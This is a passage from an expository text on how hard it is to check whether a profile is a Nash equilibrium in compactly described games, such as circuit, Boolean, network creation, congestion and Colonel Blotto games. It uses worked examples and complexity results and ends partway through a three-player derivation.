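Sometimes two players affect each other only if they make certain choices. Jiang and colleagues give the example of vendors choosing where to sell ice cream or strawberries along a beach. Vendors at opposite ends don't affect each other, but any two might choose neighboring spots, so a graphical game would have to link every pair.

An action-graph game uses a network whose nodes are actions instead of players. The payoff from an action depends only on how many players choose each neighbouring action, and an action can be its own neighbour. With n players, A actions in total and at most I neighbours per action, describing the game takes at most A · C(n − 1 + I, I) payoffs.

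In another of their examples, players decide where to open coffee shops on a grid of city blocks, or stay out of the market. A shop's profit depends on the number of shops on the same block, on surrounding blocks and everywhere else. With 100 players and 30 blocks, a basic action graph needs about 6 × 10³⁰ payoffs, because it records how many shops are on every block. Jiang and colleagues therefore add two nodes for each block, one that totals the shops on surrounding blocks and one that totals the shops everywhere else. Each block then needs 171,700 payoffs, and the whole game needs about 5.2 million.

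With such extra nodes, and payoffs that can be sums, action-graph games can represent all the previous types about as compactly as those types' own formats, except for hypergraphical games, which Jiang and colleagues don't discuss. Action-graph games can also represent any other game, but a game without structure needs as many payoffs as the full table. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) extends the format to players with private information.

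### Rules written as circuits

A circuit game replaces lists of payoffs with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on bits. Each player's strategy is a string of bits, and each player has a circuit that computes their payoff from all the players' strings. Schoenebeck and Vadhan use this format because it covers essentially any game whose payoffs are quick to compute.

Circuit games need not be of polynomial type. If two bidders each name a 100-bit number and the higher bid wins, each has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, but a few hundred logical operations can compare the bids. Because circuit games are so general, checking an equilibrium can be far harder for them than for graphical games, where it is in P.

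The table below compares the number of payoffs or delays for 100 players.

| Description | Numbers needed | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | n · mⁿ | 1.27 × 10³² | 5.15 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Graphical, three neighbours | n · m⁴ | 1,600 | 8,100 |
| Polymatrix | n(n − 1)m² | 39,600 | 89,100 |
| Symmetric | m · C(n + m − 2, m − 1) | 200 | 15,150 |
| Anonymous | n · m · C(n + m − 2, m − 1) | 20,000 | 1,515,000 |
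| Congestion, one facility per action | n · m | 200 | 300 |
| Action-graph | Depends on the network | 200 if symmetric | 15,150 if symmetric |
| Circuit | Size of the circuits | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

### Why most games have no short description

A counting argument proves that no format can make the descriptions of most games much shorter than their payoff tables. Consider games with n players, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. The payoff table has N = n · 2ⁿ entries, so there are 2ᴺ different tables. Any description is a string of bits, and different games need different strings. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁹ strings of at most N − 20 bits, so fewer than one game in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than its table. For 100 players, the table has about 1.27 × 10³² bits.

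The argument covers circuits, computer programs and any other format chosen in advance. Ignoring the names of players and actions saves at most 625 bits for 100 players, because there are 100! · 2¹⁰⁰ ways to relabel them.

Recording only which action is better for each player against each combination of the others' actions, instead of the payoffs, doesn't help much either. These comparisons are enough to check pure profiles, but they can follow any pattern, so storing them still takes 100 · 2⁹⁹ bits in most cases, half the number of payoffs in the table.

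A short description therefore always depends on structure in the situation. Jiang and colleagues observe that most large games of practical interest have a lot of structure, and suggest that this helps explain how people can reason about them. There is also a selection effect, since nobody could write down a large game without structure.

### Trading actions for players

Schoenebeck and Vadhan show how to replace a player who has many actions with several players who have two each. Suppose a player has actions a, b, c and d, with payoffs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 given the others' strategies. The actions are placed at the ends of a binary tree. A new player R at the root chooses between the pair a and b and the pair c and d. Player L chooses between a and b, and player M between c and d.

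Following the choices down from the root leads to the action the other players face. Following them down from L or M also leads to an action. Each new player receives what the original player would get from the action reached by starting at that new player, with everyone else's actions unchanged.

If the original player uses b, switching to c would gain 0.2. In the tree, R goes left, L chooses b and M chooses c. R gets 0.5 and would gain 0.2 by going right, so neither profile is an equilibrium. M has an incentive to choose c even though M's choice doesn't affect play while R goes left. Without that incentive, M might choose a bad action, and R might have no reason to go right even if the right half contained a good one.

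The construction preserves exact equilibria, including mixed ones, but it can magnify small errors. Suppose M chooses d instead of c. M could gain 0.1 by switching to c, R could gain 0.1 by going right, and L has nothing to gain. The three players are in an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, but the original player could gain 0.2 by switching from b to c. Each level of the tree can add another ε, so an ε-equilibrium of the new game guarantees only a ⌈log₂ k⌉ · ε-equilibrium of the original, where k is the largest number of actions any original player has and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 actions, the factor is 10.

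Each player with k actions is replaced by k − 1 players with two actions each. If the original game has 100 players with four actions each, the new game has 300 players. The number of pure profiles rises from 2²⁰⁰ to 2³⁰⁰, but each profile has 300 pure deviations in both games.

Trading actions for players is practical only when the actions are few enough to list. The bidder with 2¹⁰⁰ possible bids would become 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 players. The trade also doesn't make checking easier, because it turns a graphical game, where checking is already in P, into a circuit game.

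### Choosing a description

The right format depends on why most of the payoff table is redundant. Graphical games suit interactions between neighbours, and polymatrix games suit separate two-player interactions. If how many others make a choice matters but not who they are, a symmetric or anonymous game fits, or a congestion game if payoffs add up across shared facilities. Action-graph games are better when players' choices determine who affects whom, as with shops choosing locations. Circuits suit payoff rules that are easy to compute but fit none of these patterns.

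A poorly chosen format can need as many numbers as the full payoff table. A symmetric game with 100 players and two actions can be described with only 200 numbers, but describing it as a graphical game usually takes the full 1.27 × 10³², because each player's payoff usually depends on every other player's action. When several formats fit, a more specialised one usually exposes more structure that a checker can use than a circuit does.

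Real situations may only approximately have the assumed structure. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that if every payoff in a model is within δ of the true payoff, any equilibrium of the model is a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game. The factor is 2 because a gain is the difference between two payoffs, and each can be wrong by δ. The same bound holds for mixed profiles, since averaging payoffs can't increase the largest error. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) states the same factor for regret, the most a player could gain by deviating.

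Small omissions can add up in a large game. The graphical game with three neighbours per player leaves out the effects of 96 other players on each player's payoff. If each of those 96 adds between 0 and 0.001, depending on both players' actions, the model can misjudge the gain from a deviation by up to 0.096. With 2,000 players the possible error is 1.996, which is more than the whole payoff scale, so the bound is uninformative. Omitting an effect of any size is harmless if it doesn't depend on the player's own action, because it cancels out when the checker compares that player's payoffs.

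A tiny payoff error can change whether a profile is an exact equilibrium. At BRl in the three-player game, player 2 gets 6 from either action, so BRl would no longer be an equilibrium if player 2's true payoff at BLl were 6.01. A checker who knows δ can still reject a profile if some deviation gains more than 2δ in the model, because that deviation must also be profitable in the true game. For a pure profile, the payoffs need to be accurate only at the profile and at the single-player deviations from it.

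## Checking a profile in which nobody randomises

Checking a pure profile means comparing each player's payoff at the profile with the payoff from each of that player's other actions, while everyone else's action stays the same. If any of these other payoffs is higher, the profile is not an equilibrium and the check can stop. Otherwise, it is an equilibrium. Checking all the remaining deviations after finding a profitable one also reveals the largest gain, which is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

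With n players and m actions each, confirming that a pure profile is an equilibrium takes n(m − 1) comparisons and nm payoff calculations. For 1,000 players with 10 actions each, that is 9,000 comparisons and 10,000 payoff calculations, although the game has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pure profiles. If each payoff takes a millisecond to calculate, the check takes ten seconds.

A game's structure can reduce the work further. In a symmetric game, two players who use the same action face the same number of other players on each action, so checking a deviation for one also checks it for the other. The 1,000 players then need at most 10 × 9 = 90 comparisons, one for each action and each of its 9 alternatives.

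The check takes polynomial time if the game's description lists every player's actions and each payoff can be computed in polynomial time. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005) call this "general form" in *Pure Nash Equilibria*. The check also takes polynomial time when circuits compute the payoffs, as long as each player has only a few strategies. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that with two strategies per player it is P-complete, meaning that it is in P but probably can't be sped up much by running many processors in parallel. Their proof needs only one player, who chooses between a payoff of 0 and the output of a circuit whose inputs are all fixed, so checking whether 0 is the better choice requires evaluating the circuit.

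### One player with too many strategies to list

If the player also chooses the circuit's inputs, the check becomes coNP-complete. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's proof turns any circuit C with k input bits and one output bit into a one-player game. The player can decline and get 0, or choose k bits and get C's output for those bits. Declining is an equilibrium exactly when C outputs 0 on every input.

A circuit that never outputs 1 is called unsatisfiable, and deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. Any procedure that checks equilibria of circuit games can be used to decide this, so checking is coNP-hard. It is also in coNP, since a single profitable deviation refutes a false claim of equilibrium.

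For example, let C have three input bits and output 1 if the first bit differs from the second and the second differs from the third. A single run of C on the input 010 gives 1, which proves that declining is not an equilibrium. If C also requires the first and third bits to differ, no input gives 1, because at least two of any three bits are equal, so declining becomes an equilibrium.

We can rule out all eight inputs here in a single sentence. With 100 bits there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ inputs, and there may be no short argument that rules them all out. If every unsatisfiable circuit had a short proof of unsatisfiability, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

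Allowing an error ε below 1 doesn't make the check easier, because the player's best possible gain from leaving 0 is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Declining is therefore an ε-equilibrium only if it is an exact equilibrium. If ε were 1 or more, every profile would pass, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a game with only one player, so it doesn't depend on interaction between players. The same idea works in less artificial games. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) applies it to elections in which one voter can improve the result exactly when a given formula is satisfiable, so checking a pure equilibrium is coNP-complete in primary elections too.

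These results concern worst-case circuits. In practice, a checker can search for a profitable deviation with a satisfiability solver, a program that can often handle formulas with many thousands of variables. The claim is false if the solver finds such a deviation and true if it proves that no player has one. If the solver runs out of time, the checker still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

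### Players who control several variables

In a Boolean game, each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, a logical formula that may also include other players' variables. The player gets 1 if the goal is met and 0 otherwise. A strategy sets all the variables a player controls, so a player with p variables has 2ᵖ pure strategies. *Boolean games revisited* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, 2006) extended these games from two opposed players to any number of players with any goals.

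They also give a simple test for a pure equilibrium. A player whose goal is met has the highest possible payoff, so the checker can skip that player. For each remaining player, the checker looks for a setting of that player's own variables that would meet the goal while the other variables stay fixed. The profile is an equilibrium if no remaining player has such a setting.

One of their examples is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of n prisoners either covers for the others or denounces them, and a prisoner goes free if he denounces the others or if nobody denounces anyone. If exactly one of 100 prisoners denounces, the other 99 do not go free. Any of them could go free by denouncing too, so this profile is not an equilibrium. The profiles in which all 100 cover or all 100 denounce are equilibria. There are 2¹⁰⁰ profiles, but each prisoner controls only one variable, so checking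 a given profile requires trying at most 100 deviations.

The check gets harder when the same variables belong to fewer players. With 100 true-or-false variables, there are 100 deviations to rule out if 100 players control one each, and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 if one player controls them all. The answer may also change. Suppose a is false and b is true, and the goal is for a to be true and b false. If two players share this goal and control one variable each, neither can reach it alone, so the profile is an equilibrium. If one player controls both, that player can switch both, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

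Dunne and Wooldridge note in *Towards Tractable Boolean Games* that checking a pure equilibrium of a Boolean game is coNP-complete. The circuit proof carries over with one extra variable. A single player controls all the variables in a formula F and a new variable x, and has the goal "F and x". Setting x to false corresponds to declining in the circuit proof. A profile with x false misses the goal, and it is an equilibrium exactly when F is unsatisfiable.

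The check becomes easy again if each player's goal is written in disjunctive normal form, even though the players have as many strategies as before. A goal in this form is a list of alternatives, each requiring certain variables to be true and certain others to be false. For a player whose goal is unmet, we need to look only at each alternative's requirements on other players' variables. If these all hold for some alternative, the player can meet the rest by setting their own variables, and so has a profitable deviation. Otherwise, the player has no profitable deviation.

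One pass over the list is enough, even for a player with 100 variables and 2¹⁰⁰ strategies. Any goal can be written as such a list, but the list may be very long. A goal that requires at least one variable from each of 50 separate pairs becomes a list of 2⁵⁰ alternatives (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵).

### Building a network

In the network creation game that Fabrikant and colleagues introduced in 2003, each player is a point in a network and can buy links to other players at a price of α each. Anyone can use a link once someone has paid for it. A player's cost is the price of the links they buy plus the sum of their distances to everyone else, counted in links. A pure strategy is a set of other players to link to, so in a game with 100 players, each has 2⁹⁹, or about 6.3 × 10²⁹, pure strategies.

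Serna (2026), in *Network Creation Games*, proves that computing a best response in this game is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Let α be between 1 and 2, and let a newcomer join a network of n players, none of whom has bought a link to the newcomer. If someone is three or more steps away, a direct link to that player saves at least 2 and costs less than 2, so it is worth buying. In a best response, everyone is therefore at distance 1 or 2. If the newcomer buys d links, the cost is

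αd + d + 2(n − d) = 2n + (α − 1)d.

Since α is greater than 1, the newcomer wants as few links as possible. The best response is to link to the smallest set of players such that everyone else is next to someone in the set. Finding such a set, called a minimum dominating set, is NP-hard. *Locality-based Network Creation Games* (2016) extends the result to players who see only the nearby part of the network.

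Suppose α is 1.5 and the existing network is a line of six players, numbered 1 to 6. The newcomer's best response is to link to players 2 and 5, at a cost of 13. Linking to 1, 4 and 6 costs 13.5, but a checker who tests these three links by adding, removing or swapping one at a time will find no improvement. Adding or removing a link raises the cost to at least 14, and no set of three links costs less than 13.5. To save the 0.5, the newcomer has to change several links at once.

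A profile that passes this simpler test is called a greedy equilibrium. Passing the test can still limit how much a player could gain by deviating. *Strategic Network Creation for Enabling Greedy Routing* (2024) cites results for related games in which no player at a greedy equilibrium can reduce their cost by more than a factor of three.

Some profiles are easy to check even though finding a best response is NP-hard. Suppose everyone except one central player buys a single link to the centre, forming a star. The central player buys nothing and is next to everyone, so no other strategy would cost that player less. Any other player has to buy at least one link to stay connected. With d links, that player is at distance 1 from d players and at least 2 from the rest, so the cost is at least 2(n − 1) + (α − 1)d, where n now counts everyone in the game. If α is at least 1, this bound is lowest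 at d = 1, and the link to the centre achieves it, so the star is an equilibrium. This argument covers all 2⁹⁹ strategies of each player in a 100-player game.

Similar arguments can rule out profitable deviations for individual players. *On a Bounded Budget Network Creation Game* (2011) studies a game in which each player has a fixed number of links to place and computing a best response is again NP-hard. But a player who reaches everyone within two steps is playing a best response, unless that player and another have both placed the link between them. A checker can identify such players by measuring distances, and needs to search for profitable deviations only for the other players.

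### Shortest routes

In a network congestion game, each strategy is a route. A driver can have as many strategies as the players above, but finding a best response is routine. Once the other drivers' routes are fixed, we know the delay one more driver would face on each road, and the best response is the route with the smallest total delay. On the street grid described earlier, checking a profile of 100 drivers takes 100 runs of a route-finding program.

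A driver who is considering a new route has to be counted in the delays on that route. Suppose two drivers travel from S to T, and the delay on each road depends on k, the number of drivers on it. The delays are k from S to A, 2k from A to T, 2k from S to B, k from B to T, and k on a connecting road from A to B. Driver 1 goes through A and driver 2 goes through B, so each has a total delay of 3.

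The connecting road is empty, so a route finder that uses the current delays treats it as taking no time. It gives driver 1 a time of only 2 on the route S, A, B, T, and a checker who relies on this wrongly rejects the profile. Driver 1 would actually need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, because switching would add traffic to the connecting road and to the road from B to T. Going through B directly would take 6. Driver 2's alternatives would also take 4 and 6, so the profile is an equilibrium.

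How easy this is depends on what counts as a strategy. If each driver also had to stop at a list of addresses in any order, finding a best response would mean solving a travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

Finding an equilibrium here appears to be much harder than checking one. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) prove that finding one is complete for CLS, a class of search problems inside PPAD with no known polynomial-time algorithm. This is true even if each road's delay is proportional to its number of users.

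### Soldiers and battlefields

In Colonel Blotto, a game that Émile Borel introduced in 1921, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. In the classic version, whoever sends the most soldiers to a battlefield wins its value, and a player's payoff is the total value they win. With B soldiers and k battlefields, a player has C(B + k − 1, k − 1) pure strategies. For 100 soldiers and 10 battlefields, that is about 4.26 trillion.

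Because the payoffs add up, a checker can find a best response one battlefield at a time, a method known as dynamic programming. Let w_f(b) be the payoff from sending b soldiers to battlefield f, given what the others do, and let V_f(s) be the most a player can earn from the first f battlefields with exactly s soldiers. Then

V_f(s) = the largest value of V_{f−1}(s − b) + w_f(b), for b from 0 to s.

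The calculation starts from V₀(0) = 0, and the best response earns V_k(B).

Suppose two players have four soldiers each, three battlefields are worth 5, 3 and 2, and ties split the value equally. Someone claims that both players sending 2, 1 and 1 soldiers is an equilibrium. Each player then earns 5. The table gives the most that one of them could earn.

| Soldiers used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
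| First battlefield | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| First two | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| All three | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |

The last entry is above 5, so the claim is false. Tracing the choices back gives the deviation, which sends 3 soldiers to the first battlefield, 1 to the second and none to the third.

For 100 soldiers and 10 battlefields, the method takes at most 51,510 additions per player. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, describe the same structure as a network. Each node represents how many battlefields a player has dealt with and how many soldiers they have used, and each path through the network is one way to divide the soldiers. A best response in Blotto is therefore the path with the highest total payoff, and finding it is like finding the route with the least total delay.

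The work grows with the square of the number of soldiers, which is a problem if that number has many digits. Against a pure profile, each battlefield has a value and takes a fixed number of soldiers to win, and the player wants the most valuable set they can win with the soldiers they have. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the numbers have many digits.

Finding an equilibrium can be easier than checking an arbitrary profile. Pollatos and Kontogiannis consider a version of the game in which every player tied for the most soldiers gets the full value of the battlefield, and they find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time, however large the budgets are. Finding a best response to an arbitrary profile in that version is still a knapsack problem.

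If tied players split the value equally, the comparison between finding an equilibrium and checking a profile reverses. In October 2026, Pollatos and Kontogiannis proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players, when players can value the same battlefield differently. The budgets in their proof are small enough for dynamic programming, so checking a pure profile in these games takes polynomial time.

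### When a hard best response makes checking hard

If we can compute best responses quickly, we can also check a profile quickly, by computing one best response for each player and comparing its payoff with the player's current payoff. The number of strategies matters only if there is no better way to find the best one than to try them all.

If the game allows another action, a fast equilibrium check can also be used to find the value of a best response. We add an action that gives player i a payoff of t whatever the others do, and give everyone else a constant payoff so that they have no reason to deviate. The profile in which player i uses the new action is an equilibrium exactly when none of player i's other strategies has a payoff above t. A binary search on t, starting at 1/2, finds player i's best payoff to within a millionth in 20 checks. In the circuit game, the new action is declining.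 In Blotto, it can be winning an extra battlefield that takes the whole budget.

It is not obvious how to add such an action to a network creation game, since every strategy is a set of links. Bilò, Cohen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Temporal Network Creation Games* that computing a best response is NP-hard in most of these games, but that the difficulty of checking whether a profile is an equilibrium was still unknown for most of them.

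In one network game, players buy links that each work at only one time, and they want to reach everyone along links whose times never decrease. Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium of this game is NP-hard if there are at least three different times. The proof uses a profile in which one player has bought links that represent a collection of sets covering a list of items. This profile is an equilibrium exactly when no smaller collection covers the list. In an older model by Bala and Goyal, links work at all times and players care only about how many others they can reach. Best responses are easy to compute in that model because a player never needs more than one link to each connected part of the network.

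In one of the games in *Strategic Network Creation for Enabling Greedy Routing*, the difficulty of checking an equilibrium depends on α, the price of a link. If every two players are at distance 1 or 2 in the underlying space, the check takes polynomial time when α is at most 1/2 and is NP-hard when α is higher, even though the players have the same strategies at every price.

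## Computing expected payoffs exactly when players randomise

When players randomise, a checker still compares each player's payoff with what the player's other actions would earn. Each of these payoffs is now an average over the other players' random choices. If player i plays action a, the expected payoff is

uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) = Σ (product of the others' probabilities) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over every combination s₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. It has up to mⁿ⁻¹ terms, and the sum for the profile as a whole has up to mⁿ.

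Suppose each of 100 players chooses between two actions by tossing a coin. There are only 200 pure deviations to rule out, two for each player, but the expected payoff from each is a sum of 2⁹⁹ terms, or about 6.3 × 10²⁹. A program that adds a billion terms a second would need about 20 trillion years to compute one such sum.

The sum becomes very hard to compute only when many players randomise, because actions with zero probability contribute nothing to it. If 20 players each randomise between two actions and the other 80 play fixed actions, each sum has at most about a million terms. The same is true of a game with two players who each mix over 1,000 actions.

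### A majority vote inside a game

Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that for circuit games, a shortcut for computing the exact expected payoff without adding up all the terms would also solve every counting problem in #P.

A circuit C with n input bits, where n is even, defines a game with n + 1 players who each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 gets 1/2 for choosing 0, and the output of C on the other players' choices for choosing 1. The other n players play matching pennies in pairs. In the claimed equilibrium, player 1 chooses 1 and everyone else tosses a fair coin.

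The coin tossers can't gain by deviating, since a fair coin is a best response to a fair coin in matching pennies. If M of the 2ⁿ inputs make C output 1, player 1's expected payoff is M/2ⁿ, and switching to 0 would give 1/2. The profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when at least half of the inputs satisfy C.

With two inputs, there are three players and four equally likely inputs:

| Circuit | Inputs that give 1 | Player 1 expects | Gain from switching to 0 | Equilibrium? |
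|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | no |
| OR | 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 | yes |
| Exclusive or | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes |

A few hundred random draws would be enough to tell AND from OR. But when C has 100 inputs, the answer can depend on a single assignment of values to them. If 2⁹⁹ − 1 assignments satisfy C, player 1 gains 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by switching and the claim is false, but one more satisfying assignment would make it true. The proof sets the tolerance ε at 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, half the smallest possible gain, so a checker can't ignore such a difference.

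A fast checker could also find M, the exact number of inputs that satisfy C. Changing player 1's safe payoff from 1/2 to k/2ⁿ makes the check test whether at least k inputs satisfy C. When n = 100, a binary search over k finds M in 101 checks.

The reverse also holds, so a fast way to count would give a fast exact check. A player who chooses 1 with probability 3/7 can be treated as drawing at random from seven tickets, three of which are marked 1. If all payoffs are 0 or 1, the expected payoff is the number of ticket combinations that give a payoff of 1, divided by the total number of combinations. Counting the combinations that give 1 is a #P problem. Payoffs that are other fractions need one extra draw. For a payoff of 2/5, that draw is from five tickets, two of which win.

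### Many players and many strategies together

For circuit games with two actions per player, Schoenebeck and Vadhan conclude that checking whether a mixed profile is a Nash equilibrium is complete for P with a #P oracle. That class contains the problems a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get the answer to any #P question in one step. By Toda's theorem, the check is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary circuit game has a pure equilibrium.

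In the majority game, player 1 has only one possible deviation, and the difficulty is working out whether it is profitable. Pure profiles, by contrast, are hard to check because doing so can mean finding a profitable deviation among exponentially many.

If players can also have exponentially many strategies, expected payoffs are hard to compute and there are too many deviations to check one by one. Checking an equilibrium is then complete for coNP with a #P oracle, even if only one player has more than two strategies. A single profitable deviation is enough to refute a claimed equilibrium, and the oracle can compute that deviation's payoff.

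In the hardness proof, player 1 can decline and get 0, or submit a string that describes a computation. The computation may rely on the number M of inputs that satisfy a circuit C, so the string includes a guess k of M. The game has to penalise wrong guesses even though nobody has computed M.

It does this with two groups of coin tossers, each of which supplies a random input to C. Let q be the number of input bits, and let A and B be the two outputs, each 0 or 1. The penalty is

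4^q · AB − 2^q · k(A + B) + k².

A and B each average M/2^q. Because the groups toss their coins independently, AB averages (M/2^q)². The expected penalty is therefore M² − 2kM + k² = (M − k)², which is 0 for a correct guess and at least 1 for a wrong one.

For OR with two inputs, M is 3. If player 1 guesses 3, the penalty is 1 when both outputs are 1, −3 when exactly one is, and 9 when neither is. These outcomes have probabilities 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16, so the expected penalty is 0. For a guess of 2, it is 1. For a computation that refutes the statement being tested, player 1 gets 1 minus the penalty, so declining is an equilibrium exactly when no such computation exists. The proof then rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

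The table compares pure and mixed profiles.

| Type of game | Checking a pure profile | Checking a mixed profile exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical | in P | in P |
| Circuit, many players, two actions each | P-complete | complete for P with a #P oracle |
| Circuit, fixed number of players, many strategies | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Circuit, many players, many strategies | coNP-complete | complete for coNP with a #P oracle |

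In the third row, randomising does not change the complexity class. The profile has to list every strategy a player uses with positive probability, so the sum is only polynomially longer than the profile.

### Mixed profiles in Boolean games

In a Boolean game, every payoff is 0 or 1, but another player's coin toss can give player 1 a safe choice with an expected payoff of 1/2. Let player 1 control one variable x and have the goal "x and F, or not x and z", where F is a formula about other players' variables and z belongs to one more player. Everyone except player 1 tosses a fair coin to set their variable and has a goal that can't be satisfied, so none of them can gain by deviating. Setting x to false succeeds half the time, and setting it to true succeeds as often as F is true. Setting x to true is therefore an equilibrium strategy exactly when at least half of the assignments satisfy F.

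*Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) adapts the circuit proof to prove that checking a mixed profile is as hard as any problem in coNP with a #P oracle when players can control many variables. The penalties come from side games that player 1 wins with the required probability.

The profile also has to be short. In the first version of the construction, a player mixes over exponentially many strategies, which makes the profile so long that adding up every term takes only polynomial time in the profile's length. Ianovski therefore replaces a player who draws a large random number with many players who each toss a coin for one of its bits. Fifty players can produce 2⁵⁰ equally likely numbers this way, and describing their strategies takes only 50 probabilities.

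Ianovski gives an exponential-time upper bound. When a profile's probabilities are written as fractions, the ticket argument gives a tighter bound, because a refuter can name a deviation and use the oracle to count the winning combinations. This tighter bound matches the hardness result. If the number of players is fixed, the problem is in coNP.

### Descriptions that make the sum easy

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden say that a succinct game has the polynomial expectation property if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any player's expected payoff from the game's description and a mixed profile whose probabilities are written as fractions. They use this property to compute correlated equilibria, but it is just as useful for checking a Nash equilibrium. If every player has few enough actions to list, a checker can run the algorithm once for each action of each player, keeping the other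 players' strategies fixed. For 100 players with two actions each, this takes 200 runs.

In a graphical game, a player's expected payoff can be computed exactly in time polynomial in the size of the game's description, because it depends only on the strategies of that player and their neighbours. The sum has no more terms than the payoff table that the description already gives for that player.

In a polymatrix game, a checker can compute a player's expected payoff exactly by averaging the payoff from each two-player game separately and adding the results, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In a hypergraphical game, the checker combines this method with enumeration, going through the joint strategies within each small group of players to find the group's average payoff and then adding the averages.

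This method doesn't work when a player's payoff is the largest of the pairwise payoffs instead of their sum. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* describes another method, which goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and computes the probability that each is the largest. Suppose one opponent gives the player 3 or 1, a second gives 2 or 0, and both toss fair coins. The largest payoff is 3 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, for an average of 2.25. With n players and m actions each, the method goes through about nm payoffs instead of mⁿ⁻¹ combinations of opponents' actions.

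For some ways of combining pairwise payoffs, the expected payoff is still hard to compute. If each pairwise result is 0 or 1 and an arbitrary logical formula turns the results into a payoff, computing the expected payoff is NP-hard, because the expected payoff is above 0 exactly when some combination of results satisfies the formula.

A game can also be easy to check without having the property. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 and receives half that number plus half the output of a circuit that depends only on the others' choices. The expected payoff may be #P-hard to compute, but the circuit contributes the same amount whichever action the player chooses, so choosing 1 always earns 1/2 more. A checker who compares the two actions directly doesn't need to run the circuit.

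### Counting how many others choose an action

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many of the others choose an action, not on which ones do. A checker therefore needs the probability of each possible count, which it can compute with dynamic programming by adding one player at a time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use this method for congestion games.

With two actions, let wⱼ be the probability that the j-th of the other players chooses the first action, and let Pⱼ(r) be the probability that exactly r of the first j do. Either the j-th player chooses the second action and the number stays the same, or the j-th player chooses the first action and the number goes up by one. This gives

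Pⱼ(r) = (1 − wⱼ) · Pⱼ₋₁(r) + wⱼ · Pⱼ₋₁(r − 1).

Suppose four commuters each choose between a bridge and a ferry, and three of them take the bridge with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The table shows the probability that none, one, two or all of these three take the bridge.

| Commuters included | None on the bridge | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First two | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
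| All three | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

For example, the 0.46 in the last row is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4.

The bridge gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if nobody else is on it, 0.8 with one other commuter, 0.3 with two and 0 with three. Its expected payoff is 0.24 + 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.686. If the ferry always gives 0.7 and player 1 takes the bridge, player 1 can gain 0.014 on average by switching to the ferry, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

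Using the average number of other commuters on the bridge, which is 1.1, gives the wrong answer. Interpolating between the payoffs for one and two commuters gives about 0.75, which would lead a checker to conclude wrongly that player 1 prefers the bridge.

For 100 players, each player's table has 5,049 entries, while the others' actions can combine in 2⁹⁹ ways. With more than two actions, each entry records how many players choose each action. The last row has one entry for each way the other players can divide among the actions. The game's description already lists a payoff for each of these, so the work stays polynomial in the length of the description.

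In a congestion game, a checker makes one such table for each facility, such as a road. The probability that a driver uses a road is the total probability of the driver's routes that include it. The table gives the road's expected delay for one more driver, and a route's expected delay is the sum of the expected delays on its roads. The best response is again a shortest route, measured by expected delay, so a checker can handle drivers with billions of possible routes if their mixed strategies are short enough to write down.

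### Equilibria that can't be written in fractions

All these methods need a profile whose probabilities are rational numbers, and some games have no exact equilibrium of this kind. With two players, once we know which actions each player uses, each player's equilibrium conditions are linear in the other player's probabilities. Linear conditions with rational coefficients have a rational solution if they have any solution. With three players, the conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so the solutions can involve square roots.

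For example, suppose player 1 chooses between a safe action that pays 1/2 and a bold action that pays 1 if players 2 and 3 both join and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 each get 3/8 for staying out. Joining pays 1/2 if player 1 plays safe, plus another 1/4 if the other one joins too.

If player 1 always plays safe, joining gives a payoff of at least 1/2, so players 2 and 3 both join and player 1 should be bold. If player 1 is always bold, joining gives a payoff of at most 1/4, so both stay out and player 1 should play safe. Player 1 must therefore mix in any equilibrium, which requires both of player 1's actions to have the same expected payoff. If players 2 and 3 join with probabilities q and r, this means qr = 1/2.

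Player 2 can't join with certainty. Player 3 would then have to join with probability 1/2, and would do that only if player 1 played safe with probability 1/4. But joining would then earn player 2 only 1/4. The same argument rules out player 3 joining with certainty, so both of them mix. If p is the probability that player 1 plays safe, their two conditions are

p/2 + r/4 = 3/8 and p/2 + q/4 = 3/8.

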